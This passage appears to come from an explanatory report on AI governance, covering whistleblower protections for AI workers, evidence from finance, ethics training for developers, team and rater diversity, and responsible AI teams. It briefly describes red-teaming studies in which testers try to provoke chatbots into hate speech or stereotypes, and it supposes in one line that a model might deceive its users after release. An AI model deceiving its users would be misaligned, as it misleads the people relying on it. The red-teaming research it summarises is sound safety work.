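New York's law is broader because an employee can report a substantial danger even if it is legal. In September 2026 Attorney General Letitia James urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through a confidential website that accepts anonymous complaints. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) notes that her appeal did not name a company or an investigation. Two months later, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy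 threats* (2026), James announced a unit to enforce AI safety rules. From January the unit will also enforce the RAISE Act, the state law that contains the 72-hour rule. An insider could tell the unit about an incident that a company had failed to report, and James could then sue.

The EU protects whistleblowers only if they report a breach of law, but ignoring a danger can itself be a breach, because the AI Act obliges the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, but the EU's whistleblower directive did not cover reports of AI Act breaches until August 2026. An employee in San Francisco can also write to the AI Office, though she would probably struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

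The federal bill would fill most of the American gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal. They write that its defining feature is its protection for employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken the law. They note that federal employees have had this standard for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. But Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). As of August 2026,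 no version of the whistleblower bill had become law.

A whistleblower can lose her protection by reporting to the wrong recipient. In 2018, the US Supreme Court ruled that a financial law's strongest protection against retaliation did not cover a man who had reported only to his managers. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that the law should protect the warning whatever channel it goes through. None of the laws in the table clearly protects an employee who takes a concern to a private evaluator such as METR. This may become a serious gap as companies bring evaluators into their offices, because evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. Lawmakers could close this gap by adding approved evaluators to the list of recipients.

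A right to sue may also be less likely than it appears to get an engineer her job back if she is fired for reporting a danger. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined more than 700 decisions on complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. Only 3.6% of the employees won at the first stage, and 6.5% of those who appealed won the appeal. Some of the complaints were surely weak, but officials and judges also read the law narrowly.

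### What happened in finance

Finance has had whistleblower laws for long enough to study them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who revealed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator responsible for catching such frauds. The study covers only frauds that somebody discovered, so it can't show how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet. But it suggests why they might, since in 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee reported being dismissed, pushed out or moved to different duties.

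Most reports never reach a regulator. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) obtained more than a million internal reports from NAVEX, which runs hotlines for American listed companies. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much companies differ) in hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over the next three years.

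This is good evidence that a busy hotline is not a bad sign, and that receiving no complaints should probably worry a manager. It is weaker evidence that hotlines prevent harm, because they were not randomly assigned, and companies with decent managers may both receive more reports and break fewer laws.

*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) compares companies whose employees complained to the US labour department between 2003 and 2010 with similar companies. After the complaints, the accused companies became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax for at least two years. Employees tend to complain when things are at their worst, so some of the improvement might have come anyway, though the comparison with similar companies helps to rule this out. The accused companies changed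 even though few complainants won, so being watched may have mattered more to them than losing a case.

### Paying people to report

Since 2011 the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The older False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep a share of the money recovered.

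These rewards seem to bring people forward. Dyck and colleagues compared health care with other industries. Health care employees can often use the False Claims Act because the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways too, but later studies with better comparisons point in the same direction. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies for which such rewards were new with companies that already faced similar rewards under state laws, where the SEC's programme changed less. Accounting fraud fell by an estimated 12% to 22% at the companies for which the rewards were new. No study of AI whistleblowers provides comparably strong evidence.

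A share of the fine would be a poor reward for AI workers, at least in California. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a 30% share of the largest fine would be $300,000. An employee who lost $2 million in equity would still be $1.7 million worse off. The EU does not pay rewards, though its fines are much larger. It can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with $20 billion in sales, that is $600 million, and a 10% share would be $60 million.

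Rewarding whistleblowers with a share of the fine can also encourage them to wait until harm has happened. An engineer who reports an insecure test environment while her managers can still fix it may prevent any violation, and then there is no fine to share. If she waits until AI agents running in it have broken into another company, she could become rich. A fund that replaced whistleblowers' lost pay and equity and covered their legal fees would avoid this problem, because it would pay the same whether or not the harm happened. However, it would attract fewer people motivated by money, and some of them have good information.

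### False alarms, leaks and trust

More reports mean more mistaken ones. Suppose a regulator receives 100 reports a month, of which 20 are true, and has the staff to investigate 50. If it picks at random, it finds 10 real problems on average. A generous reward then raises the total to 300 reports, 30 of them true. The regulator still investigates 50 but finds only 5 real problems. If someone first reads every report and throws out four fifths of the false ones, the regulator finds about 18.

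The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, more than 14,000 of them from just two people. Such bulk tips are a nuisance but fairly easy to filter out. It matters more whether rewards lower the quality of serious cases. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied what happened when court rulings made rewards under the False Claims Act more attractive. People filed more lawsuits, the government joined a larger share of them, and more ended in a settlement, which is the opposite of what a flood of baseless claims would produce.

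False alarms about AI may be harder to recognise. An accountant who reports an invented sale can attach the invoice, but a researcher who thinks a model will deceive its users after release is making a prediction, and equally capable colleagues may disagree. Most whistleblower laws protect an employee whose belief was reasonable, even if it turns out to be wrong. This is the right test for protecting the employee, but it doesn't help the recipient decide what to do, and an agency without its own AI specialists may trust whoever writes most confidently.

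Leaks are a more serious danger in AI than in accounting. A report that describes how to get around a model's safeguards could help a criminal, and details of a new training method could help a rival or a foreign government. This is a stronger reason to give employees a secure official channel than to keep them silent, since an employee with no such channel may go to a journalist. American trade secret law protects people who confidentially give secrets to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law, so an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law can't be sure she is covered.

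Companies also argue that staff can't work together if anyone might be collecting evidence. OpenAI made a similar argument when it defended the October dismissals by saying that its work required a high degree of trust. The argument has some merit. Researchers share half-formed worries more freely if they don't expect to read them in a newspaper, and a company that fears leaks may tell fewer employees about each project, so fewer people can spot a danger. But employees also need to trust their managers. People who expect managers to act on a warning have less reason to take it elsewhere, and the SEC says that most of the insiders it has rewarded had first raised the matter at work or knew that managers were already aware of it.

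### How far the evidence from finance applies

Insiders are probably even more valuable in AI than in finance. A listed company has to publish accounts that outsiders can check for oddities, while an AI company can keep its models' behaviour in training entirely private. Dyck and colleagues found that employees uncovered so many frauds partly because they had access to information, and the gap in access between employees and outsiders is wider in AI.

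The later steps look weaker. Accounting fraud is illegal, and the SEC can investigate it, fine the company and ban its directors. The companies in Wilde's study had a regulator to worry about when they cleaned up their accounts. An American who warns that an AI system is dangerous but legal may find nobody with both the expertise to judge the claim and the power to order a change. The EU's AI Office comes closest to having both, and its protection for whistleblowers is four months old. The finance studies also measured fraud, lawsuits and settlements. They do not show that fewer people got hurt, so even a perfect copy of the SEC's programme might not prevent harm from AI.

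Existing law may already cover many reports about everyday AI. If a developer of the call-centre hiring tool reported that it rejected people who had been ill, she would be reporting possible disability discrimination, which is illegal in the United States and Europe. She needs a manager who will listen and a colleague who can retrain the model more than she needs a new statute. The new laws matter most at the companies building the most powerful models, where a serious danger can be legal and known to only a few dozen people.

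Without waiting for Congress, those companies could state in every contract that confidentiality does not stop anyone from reporting a danger to a regulator, and they could give up any power over former employees' equity. They could also let an outside body receive reports and require managers to answer each one in writing by a set date. The first two measures would make it safer for the engineer to speak up in May. The required written answer would make it harder for her managers to ignore her report and run the July test anyway.

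## Does ethics training change what developers do?

Engineers can report or repair only the faults they recognise, so universities and companies try to teach developers to recognise more of them. This teaching ranges from a semester of moral philosophy to a short guide on correcting skewed data. It could change five things, and a course may change one without changing the others. The examples below concern the call-centre hiring tool whose developers first treated good attendance as the mark of a good employee.

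| What may change | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | A developer thinks to ask who misses work | Ask people whether a case raises ethical issues |
| Knowledge | She knows that attendance data can penalise people who have been ill | Set a quiz |
| Judgement in test cases | She says she would choose another target | Score her answers to written dilemmas |
| Conduct at work | She raises the problem and proposes another target | Observe her, or check the project's records |
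| The system built | The tool stops rejecting people who have been ill | Test the tool |

Most studies of ethics training measure one of the first three, partly because questionnaires are cheap and students have no products to inspect. One large experiment measured the systems themselves.

### The experiment with 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 machine learning engineers each write an algorithm to predict people's maths scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Each engineer then applied their algorithm to 20,000 new people. The researchers knew these people's real scores from an international skills test, so they could check all 8.2 million predictions. They also included pairs of people who were identical except for gender, to see whether an algorithm treated them differently.

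About four fifths of the engineers were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a large university, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups.

| Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|
| Skewed | None |
| Representative | None |
| Skewed | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Skewed | The same reminder, plus a jargon-free guide to correcting the data |

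In the experiment's public registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe a convenient but unrepresentative sample of people who fit the stereotype of who is good at maths. An algorithm trained on it would tend to underrate women, even if every record were accurate. The guide explained known corrections, such as giving more weight to the kinds of people a sample has too few of.

The skewed data caused most of the bias. Engineers with representative data wrote less biased algorithms, although nobody had warned them about bias. About a third of the benefit came indirectly, because these engineers worked longer and responded more to incentives. The researchers randomly varied the rewards within each group, for example by giving some students a higher pass mark or more extra credit. They suggest that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good. If so, a company that offers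 bonuses for fairer systems may see little improvement unless it also fixes its data.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing their variance (how widely they scatter) and not their bias (how far off they are on average). The two add up in a standard measure of error:

*mean squared error = bias² + variance*

Suppose a woman's true score is 260, and four engineers' algorithms predict 210, 230, 250 and 270. On average they underrate her by 20 points, and the mean squared error is 900. After a reminder the engineers work more carefully, and the predictions become 230, 235, 245 and 250. The mean squared error falls by almost half, to about 460, yet the algorithms still underrate her by 20 points on average. A company that judged its reminders by accuracy alone would think it had corrected the bias.

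Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias, but most of those who received it did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The success of those who understood the guide is weaker evidence than the comparisons between groups, because understanding was not randomly assigned and they may simply have been better programmers. The workshop paper reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it can't show whether either kind of help would make much difference in practice.

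Cowgill and colleagues also gave the engineers an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to look for unconscious associations, in this case between gender and careers. Engineers with low bias scores did not write less biased code, and neither did women or members of minorities. These results give reason to doubt training that aims mainly to make developers less prejudiced, though the experiment did not test such training. Engineers of the same gender tended to make similar errors, which matters for how companies put teams together.

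The experiment has important limits. The average bootcamp participant had only 1.2 years of work experience, though 31% had worked as software engineers for a household-name company. No manager was pressing them to release a product. The experiment covered one kind of fault, which statisticians know how to correct, but there is no standard correction for a badly chosen target. A written guide is also limited training, since nobody answers questions or checks the work. The experiment predates today's AI coding assistants, which might apply a correction that a hurried engineer would skip.

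No comparable experiment with developers at work seems to have followed. Deng and colleagues cite a study reporting that datasheets, the data descriptions that auditors collect, helped machine learning engineers notice and understand ethical issues in training data. But Cowgill's engineers show that such awareness may do little to improve the finished system.

### Does a code of ethics change decisions?

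Many companies and professional bodies give developers a code of ethics. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven written dilemmas and asked them to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read a short version of the code, with a link to the rest. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the dilemmas.

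One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Of the professionals who saw the code of ethics, 21 of 49 (43%) were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of 56 (38%) of those who did not see it. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a real improvement of ten percentage points. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment tested what the code of ethics adds to such a statement. It measured what people said they would do, which is probably more ethical than what they would actually do.

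McNamara and colleagues cite several studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices after seeing a code of ethics, and others that found no effect. Such codes may be a particularly poor fit for software. Gogoll and colleagues argue, in a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that codes can barely guide ethical decisions in software development.

Knowing about a real scandal was more closely linked to the answers. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 had. McNamara and colleagues suggest helping developers see parallels between their own decisions and famous failures. The idea is promising, but students who follow the news may also be more careful. Only one professional mentioned the case, so the result depends on the student data.

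### University courses

*Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a semester-long course at an American research university. The course combined ethical theory, cases of harm from technology, and role-play in which students made development decisions with little information. The researchers compared 67 students who had taken it with 315 similar students who had not. Each student read descriptions of four products, such as facial recognition software, and said how they would decide what to build. Only two of the descriptions mentioned ethical concerns.

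On a seven-point scale of moral awareness, students from the course averaged 5.77 and the others 5.20. They also gave more weight to society's goals (5.72 against 5.36) and were more inclined to seek out people with different perspectives (5.92 against 5.51). But Foster-Hanson and colleagues found no significant advantage in awareness when a description left the ethical problem unstated. Noticing unstated problems is probably the more important skill at work, since developers have to find the ethical problems in a requirements document themselves.

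Even the modest gains may not be due to the course. Students chose to take it, and those who already cared about ethics may have been more likely to enrol or to answer the survey. The researchers had planned to compare students before and after, but only 33 from the course completed both surveys. It is somewhat reassuring that those 33 did not differ noticeably from the comparison group at the start, except that they were less open-minded.

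Students who took the course were also more likely to think that developers normally put their own careers first, either because the course made them more pessimistic or because it attracted pessimists. Foster-Hanson and colleagues, whose research Google funded, ask whether students will keep to their stated priorities once they are "employees with bills to pay". Researchers would have to follow them into their jobs to find out.

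### Training for scientists and managers

Researchers have studied ethics training in science and business for much longer. Cochrane's *Preventing misconduct and promoting integrity in research and publication* (2016) reviews 31 controlled studies with 9,571 participants. Training had some effect on attitudes, but little or only a brief effect on knowledge. Practical exercises, and software that finds copied text, generally reduced students' plagiarism, though not in every study. No study tested whether training stops scientists from inventing or altering results, and none measured change in an organisation. The reviewers rated the evidence as very low quality.

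Two of the studies changed the form on which a journal asks authors what each of them contributed to a paper, rather than trying to improve the authors themselves. The change affected how truthfully they answered. Giving engineers better data similarly changes the conditions of their work.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, allow a rough comparison of outcomes. They usually express effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.25 would lift an average person above about 60% of untrained people, and an effect of 0.78 above about 78%. The table covers a 2017 review of science courses by Watts and colleagues, and *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know*, in which Medeiros, Watts and colleagues pooled 83 studies of business ethics teaching. The three figures come from *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues,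 2022). The ratings follow *Evidence Review of Business Ethics Interventions* (Gulseren and Turner, 2019), where an effect below 0.3 is minimal and one above 0.7 is large.

| Outcome | Science courses | Business courses |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Large (0.78) | No rating |
| Awareness | Moderate | Minimal |
| Moral reasoning | Moderate (0.39) | Minimal |
| Moral judgement | Minimal (0.25) | Minimal |
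| Ethical decision-making | Moderate | Large |
| Behaviour | No rating | Moderate |

The business results look encouraging because decisions and behaviour improved most, but I would be cautious about them. An earlier review of 25 programmes, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* (2009), found minimal effects on perceptions, awareness and behaviour. Gulseren and Turner also report that effects tend to be larger when the person who taught a course evaluated it. In their own analysis of 30 studies, Katsarov and colleagues counted as behaviour not only what people did, but also what they planned to do and their confidence that they could do it. *Effectiveness of tutorials for promoting educational integrity* found few studies with evidence that students behaved differently outside the training.

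The reviews agree more on how to teach. Katsarov and colleagues found that courses worked best when learners had to imagine handling a realistic problem themselves, including the emotions involved. Discussing dilemmas purely intellectually was less effective, although many teachers consider it the best method. Explaining rules and guidelines improved knowledge but not judgement. Medeiros and colleagues likewise found larger effects from courses with more practice and less lecturing. They also found that professionals gained more than undergraduates or business students.

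On this evidence, a compulsory online module on a company's AI principles, with a quiz at the end, would mainly teach the principles, although many companies would find it the easiest training to set. Katsarov and colleagues found that people learned less from compulsory courses than from voluntary ones, but this may be because volunteers are keener. In a better exercise, developers of hiring tools would get a dataset like their own, find out whom it disadvantages, and repair it while someone who knows the answer checks their work.

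### Do developers need training even if it isn't enough?

People cannot fix faults they do not recognise, so defenders of training can accept most of this and still argue that training is necessary. That is a reason to train whoever fixes the faults, but not necessarily every developer. In Cowgill's experiment, the engineers with representative data did not have to recognise the fault, because someone who knew what good data look like had already removed it. One data specialist can serve hundreds of engineers, so a company may gain more by training a few people thoroughly than by training everyone lightly.

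The argument is stronger for faults that nobody can remove in advance. Each team chooses its own target, and a central data specialist may never hear that the hiring tool's developers have chosen attendance. Someone on the team has to notice the problem, so broad awareness has some value. But in the same study of a university course, the students showed no clear advantage when nobody had pointed the problem out.

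Faults also often go unfixed after developers recognise them. In Cowgill's study, the reminder of what might be wrong hardly changed the bias in engineers' algorithms, and most engineers did not correct it even when the guide explained how. Volkswagen engineers recognised the problem and objected to their managers, but the company sold the cars anyway. McNamara and colleagues cite an estimate that the extra pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States alone. More ethics training would not have given those engineers the authority to stop the software, and many AI developers lack the time or authority to act on what they learn.

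Training therefore looks most useful for faults that recur, have a known repair and can't be removed earlier by someone else. A company could test its own course on such a fault by training 100 engineers, putting another 100 on a waiting list, and six months later giving all of them a routine task with the fault hidden in the data. If 20% of the untrained engineers corrected the fault and training raised that to 40%, a test of this size would probably detect the difference. The company could also see how many engineers noticed the fault but left it in, which an end-of-course quiz can't measure.

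## Do diverse teams build less harmful systems?

A company can hire people who are likely to run into a fault themselves, instead of training developers to notice it. Joy Buolamwini began the work that led to *Gender Shades* after face-tracking software failed to detect her dark-skinned face, a fault her lighter-skinned colleagues would not have run into.

Her experience illustrates one argument for diversity in AI, that members of an affected group notice faults other people miss. Another is that people from different backgrounds make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when a team combines their judgements. This could work even if nobody on the team is especially perceptive. Many advocates also argue that employers owe people fair hiring and pay whatever the effect on products. Evidence about products can support or weaken only the first two arguments.

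In *Discriminating Systems*, West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) describe discrimination in the AI workforce and in AI systems as "two versions of the same problem", and argue that companies have to tackle them together. At the time, women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. But an industry can have both problems without one causing the other, so these figures don't show that a more diverse staff would build different systems.

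In *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021) explain two ways a mixed team might do better. Its members may know different things. They may also share and check information more carefully, because people who look alike tend to assume they already agree. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga reject the "business case", which values diversity only as far as it improves performance. This argument makes people from marginalised groups justify their presence, while nobody asks the same of the majority.

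The arguments can also lead to different choices of team. Five wheelchair users might be the best people to test a route planner for wheelchair users, though they would not be diverse in that respect. The argument that relies on combining people's different mistakes requires a varied team.

### When mistakes cancel out

Suppose two people each estimate the same quantity, such as how well an applicant would do a job. Their errors have the same variance, *s²*, and a correlation of *r*. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of

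*(s² + s² + 2rs²) ÷ 4 = s²(1 + r) ÷ 2*

If *s²* is 100, the average has a variance of 90 when *r* is 0.8, but only 60 when *r* is 0.2. A second opinion therefore reduces the variance four times as much when it comes from someone who makes different mistakes. Adding more similar people doesn't make up for this, because the variance for *n* people is *s²(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)*, which never falls below *rs²*. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance stays above 80 however many people are added, compared with 60 for two people with a correlation of 0.2.

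Averaging can't remove a bias that both people share. If their estimates are typically 5 points too high, so is the average, however correlated their errors are. This fits the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, in which averaging a man's and a woman's predictions improved them, though women's code was no less biased than men's.

A company gets this benefit only if people work separately and someone combines the results. Most development teams write one program and choose one target for it, so there are no separate results to average. The calculation applies better to rating and testing, where several people judge the same output.

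### Evidence on developers

Few studies compare what diverse and uniform teams build. The closest is *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026), a study of 27 pairs of software engineering students. Each pair prioritised 24 proposed features for an AI loan-approval system. Eight features would make the system fairer, eight risked making it unfair (such as extra scrutiny for applicants from poor neighbourhoods) and eight were neutral.

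| Average per pair | At least one LGBTQ student (13 pairs) | Both students heterosexual (14 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair features rejected, out of 8 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair features given top priority, out of 8 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Fair features rejected or unfair ones given top priority, out of 16 | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The pairs with an LGBTQ student rejected about one more unfair feature than the other pairs, but backed fewer of the fair ones and made almost as many clear mistakes. The paper's title claims more than these results support. After the task, the researchers chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation because this gave two groups of similar size. The sample was too small for statistical tests. A pair of two gay students would also have counted as diverse, so the comparison is more about having a member of a minority in the pair than about mixing backgrounds.

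Practitioners are fairly confident that diversity helps. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 people about four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. The interviewees credited diverse teams with spotting bias, showing more empathy for users and questioning assumptions. In a case study, *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), practitioners named teams whose members have similar backgrounds as a warning sign of biased software. These are informed opinions, but neither study measured whether diverse teams' systems caused less harm.

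Research on teams in general gives less reason for confidence. In *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (2024), Wallrich and colleagues pooled more than 600 reports and found that demographic, professional and cognitive diversity were all weakly associated with better performance. The correlations were below 0.1, so each type of diversity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in team performance. The link was stronger for complex or creative tasks, which include much of AI development. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, summarising earlier meta-analyses, describe effects ranging from positive to slightly negative, with better results where members have more equal power and leaders support inclusion.

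These studies seldom include harm to outsiders in their measures of performance. A team that spends an extra week arguing about whom its product might hurt could score lower on productivity and still build something safer. The small correlations are therefore evidence against the claim that diversity makes teams better in general, but they don't show whether it makes AI products safer.

### Evidence on raters and testers

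AI companies pay people to label data and judge whether a model's output is harmful, then use these judgements to train and test models. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues asked 637 people to rate a set of 1,000 AI-generated images. They recruited about equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, and people from at least 20 of these combinations rated each image.

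The average differences were small. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a white rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference, and for women compared with men it was 0.55. But groups can differ little on average and still differ greatly over particular images. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and looked for images that a panel from one group would probably flag and a panel of everyone else would pass. Among 450 images that might be biased, they found 24 to 28 such cases, or about 6%, for each of the Black, Latino and South Asian groups. A company that compared only average scores would miss them. The share would probably be lower for ordinary output, because the researchers had deliberately picked images that divided earlier raters.

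The diverse raters also flagged many biased images that trained safety raters and two automated filters had passed. Their diversity may not explain the difference, because the trained raters were applying a written policy and nobody recorded their backgrounds. The policy may have been too narrow. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) read the 5,372 comments that the diverse raters had left and found worries that the standard categories of bias, sex and violence did not cover, such as frightening distorted faces. A diverse panel is less useful if the rating form gives its members no way to report such worries.

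*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people are better at finding harm aimed at their own group. Testers tried to make a chatbot produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, and other people judged the conversations. Judges from the targeted group said that the chatbot had broken the rules in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for outsiders. The gap was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%), but for stereotypes (44% against 41%) it could easily have been due to chance. Lived experience seems to have helped people recognise harm, but testers from the targeted group were no better than outsiders at provoking the chatbot into breaking the rules.

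Flagging more remarks as offensive is an improvement only if the flags are right, and there is no set of correct answers to check them against. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets are more legitimate judges of it. That is reasonable for insults, but it wouldn't apply to a wrong drug dose, which they had medical professionals judge.

Another experiment suggests that affected people notice bias more than others do, but that most people notice little. Participants saw training data in which every happy face was white and every unhappy face was Black. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most of them failed to notice the pattern. The study's abstract, *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), reports that Black participants perceived more bias when all the unhappy faces were Black. The participants were members of the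 public, so AI developers might do better.

### Do people from the same group see the same harms?

Demographic variety does not guarantee a variety of views. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed two large collections of ratings of hateful or offensive text, adjusting for differences in how strict individual raters were. After this adjustment, no rater characteristic, such as gender, ethnicity or education, had a clear effect by itself, but some mattered in combination with the text. Older raters, for example, reacted more strongly to hateful words. The method is designed to shrink small effects towards zero, so it may have hidden some real ones.

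*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that 92% of the variation in whether people called tweets sexist came from the tweets and at most 8% from the raters' demographics. Even so, Black raters were much more likely than white raters to call a tweet sexist, while raters from Africa were much less likely to do so. A company that treated "Black raters" as one viewpoint could easily combine people who disagree. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) adds that letting a group's dominant members decide what counts as harm to the group can harm its other members.

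Raters' political views also affect their ratings, though not much on average. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of election-related posts, raters further to the right were somewhat more likely to label posts as hate speech. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, concludes that group identity affects ratings mainly on socially charged questions and does not reliably predict an individual's ratings. A company should therefore recruit several people from each affected group and ask them to explain their ratings. This is less necessary for tasks such as judging whether two words have similar meanings.

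### Who gets heard, and who bears the cost

A diverse panel can still overlook a harm if the company decides by majority vote. Suppose a remark insults a group of people, and 80% of that group would flag it, compared with 20% of everyone else. The company shows it to five raters and acts if at least three flag it. Five raters from outside the group would reach that threshold about 6% of the time. Replacing one of them with a member of the group raises this only to 15%, because the other four usually outvote her. If her flag alone triggered a second look, the company would examine the remark 80% of the time, though it would also get more false alarms. Weidinger and colleagues used a compromise in which a third judge read both explanations and gave another verdict when two judges disagreed strongly.

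Colleagues can also discount what a minority member says even when there is no vote. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite an analysis of three decades of American doctoral dissertations, which found that students from under-represented groups produced more novel work but got less career benefit from it. They warn that a company may be setting people from these groups up to fail if it adds them to a team without supporting them and then expects better results.

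Testing AI systems for harm to one's own group can be distressing. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, a group many Koreans look down on. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express this prejudice, and 52 of their 82 attempts succeeded. Afterwards they were much more distressed and thought less of their group's standing, although their personal self-esteem did not clearly change. Five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

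Many participants also found the work empowering, and 14 wanted more time. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether outsiders doing the same task would have been less upset. It may understate the risk at a company, because the researchers excluded applicants with signs of trauma and monitored everyone else. Employers can at least pay properly for this work, let people refuse it and avoid sending every question about a minority to the same employee.

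### Which measures change who gets hired?

Fair employment is justified even if it doesn't change products, but many corporate diversity measures do little for employment either. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces over three decades, comparing the share of women and Black people in management before and after each measure. Diversity training and evaluating managers on diversity had the least effect, while mentoring and networking had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when employers made particular people responsible for progress, such as a committee or a dedicated manager, and the other measures then worked better too.

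Employers chose when to adopt these measures, so some of the gains may reflect a stronger commitment to change. The study also covers workplaces in general, not AI teams. Still, it gives a company good reason to doubt that a training session will change who builds its products. West and colleagues similarly recommended tying executives' pay to hiring and retention, along with publishing pay by race and gender.

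American policy has since turned against many such programmes. In January 2025 President Trump revoked a 1965 order requiring federal contractors to take affirmative action, and told them to certify that they run no diversity programmes that break anti-discrimination law. Meta had ended its main diversity programmes earlier that month, citing a changing legal and political climate. In February Google dropped its hiring targets for under-represented groups and pointed to its position as a federal contractor.

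The revoked order matters because Kalev and colleagues found that some diversity measures worked better at employers subject to it. These employers typically put a manager in charge of compliance. Companies can still make someone responsible for fair hiring without preferring any group. The announcements by Meta and Google don't show whether their AI teams became less diverse or their products more harmful. To find out, researchers would need workforce figures for the teams that build AI, as well as independent tests of their products before and after the change.

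## What lets a responsible AI team change a product?

A tester who notices a fault usually has to get someone else to fix it. Many large companies employ responsible AI staff to do this, but those staff rarely run the products they review. Suppose one of them works for the maker of the call-centre hiring tool and learns, two weeks before launch, that the tool rejects people who have been ill. She can write a report and ask for a meeting, but the product manager decides whether to retrain the model and miss the launch date.

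The August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues is the fullest account of how responsible AI work is done. It covers 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, then searched academic databases and followed citations until they found nothing new. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research. All nine have published studies of this kind, so they know the field well but were partly reviewing their own work.

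### What the 161 studies found

Developers have become more aware of responsible AI. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many had never thought of fairness or explainability as part of their job. Companies often tested for bias only after a public scandal, or because one employee cared. Since 2023, researchers have found more specialists with formal job titles, more routine fairness tests and wider use of toolkits that measure bias. Some companies count good documentation towards staff performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

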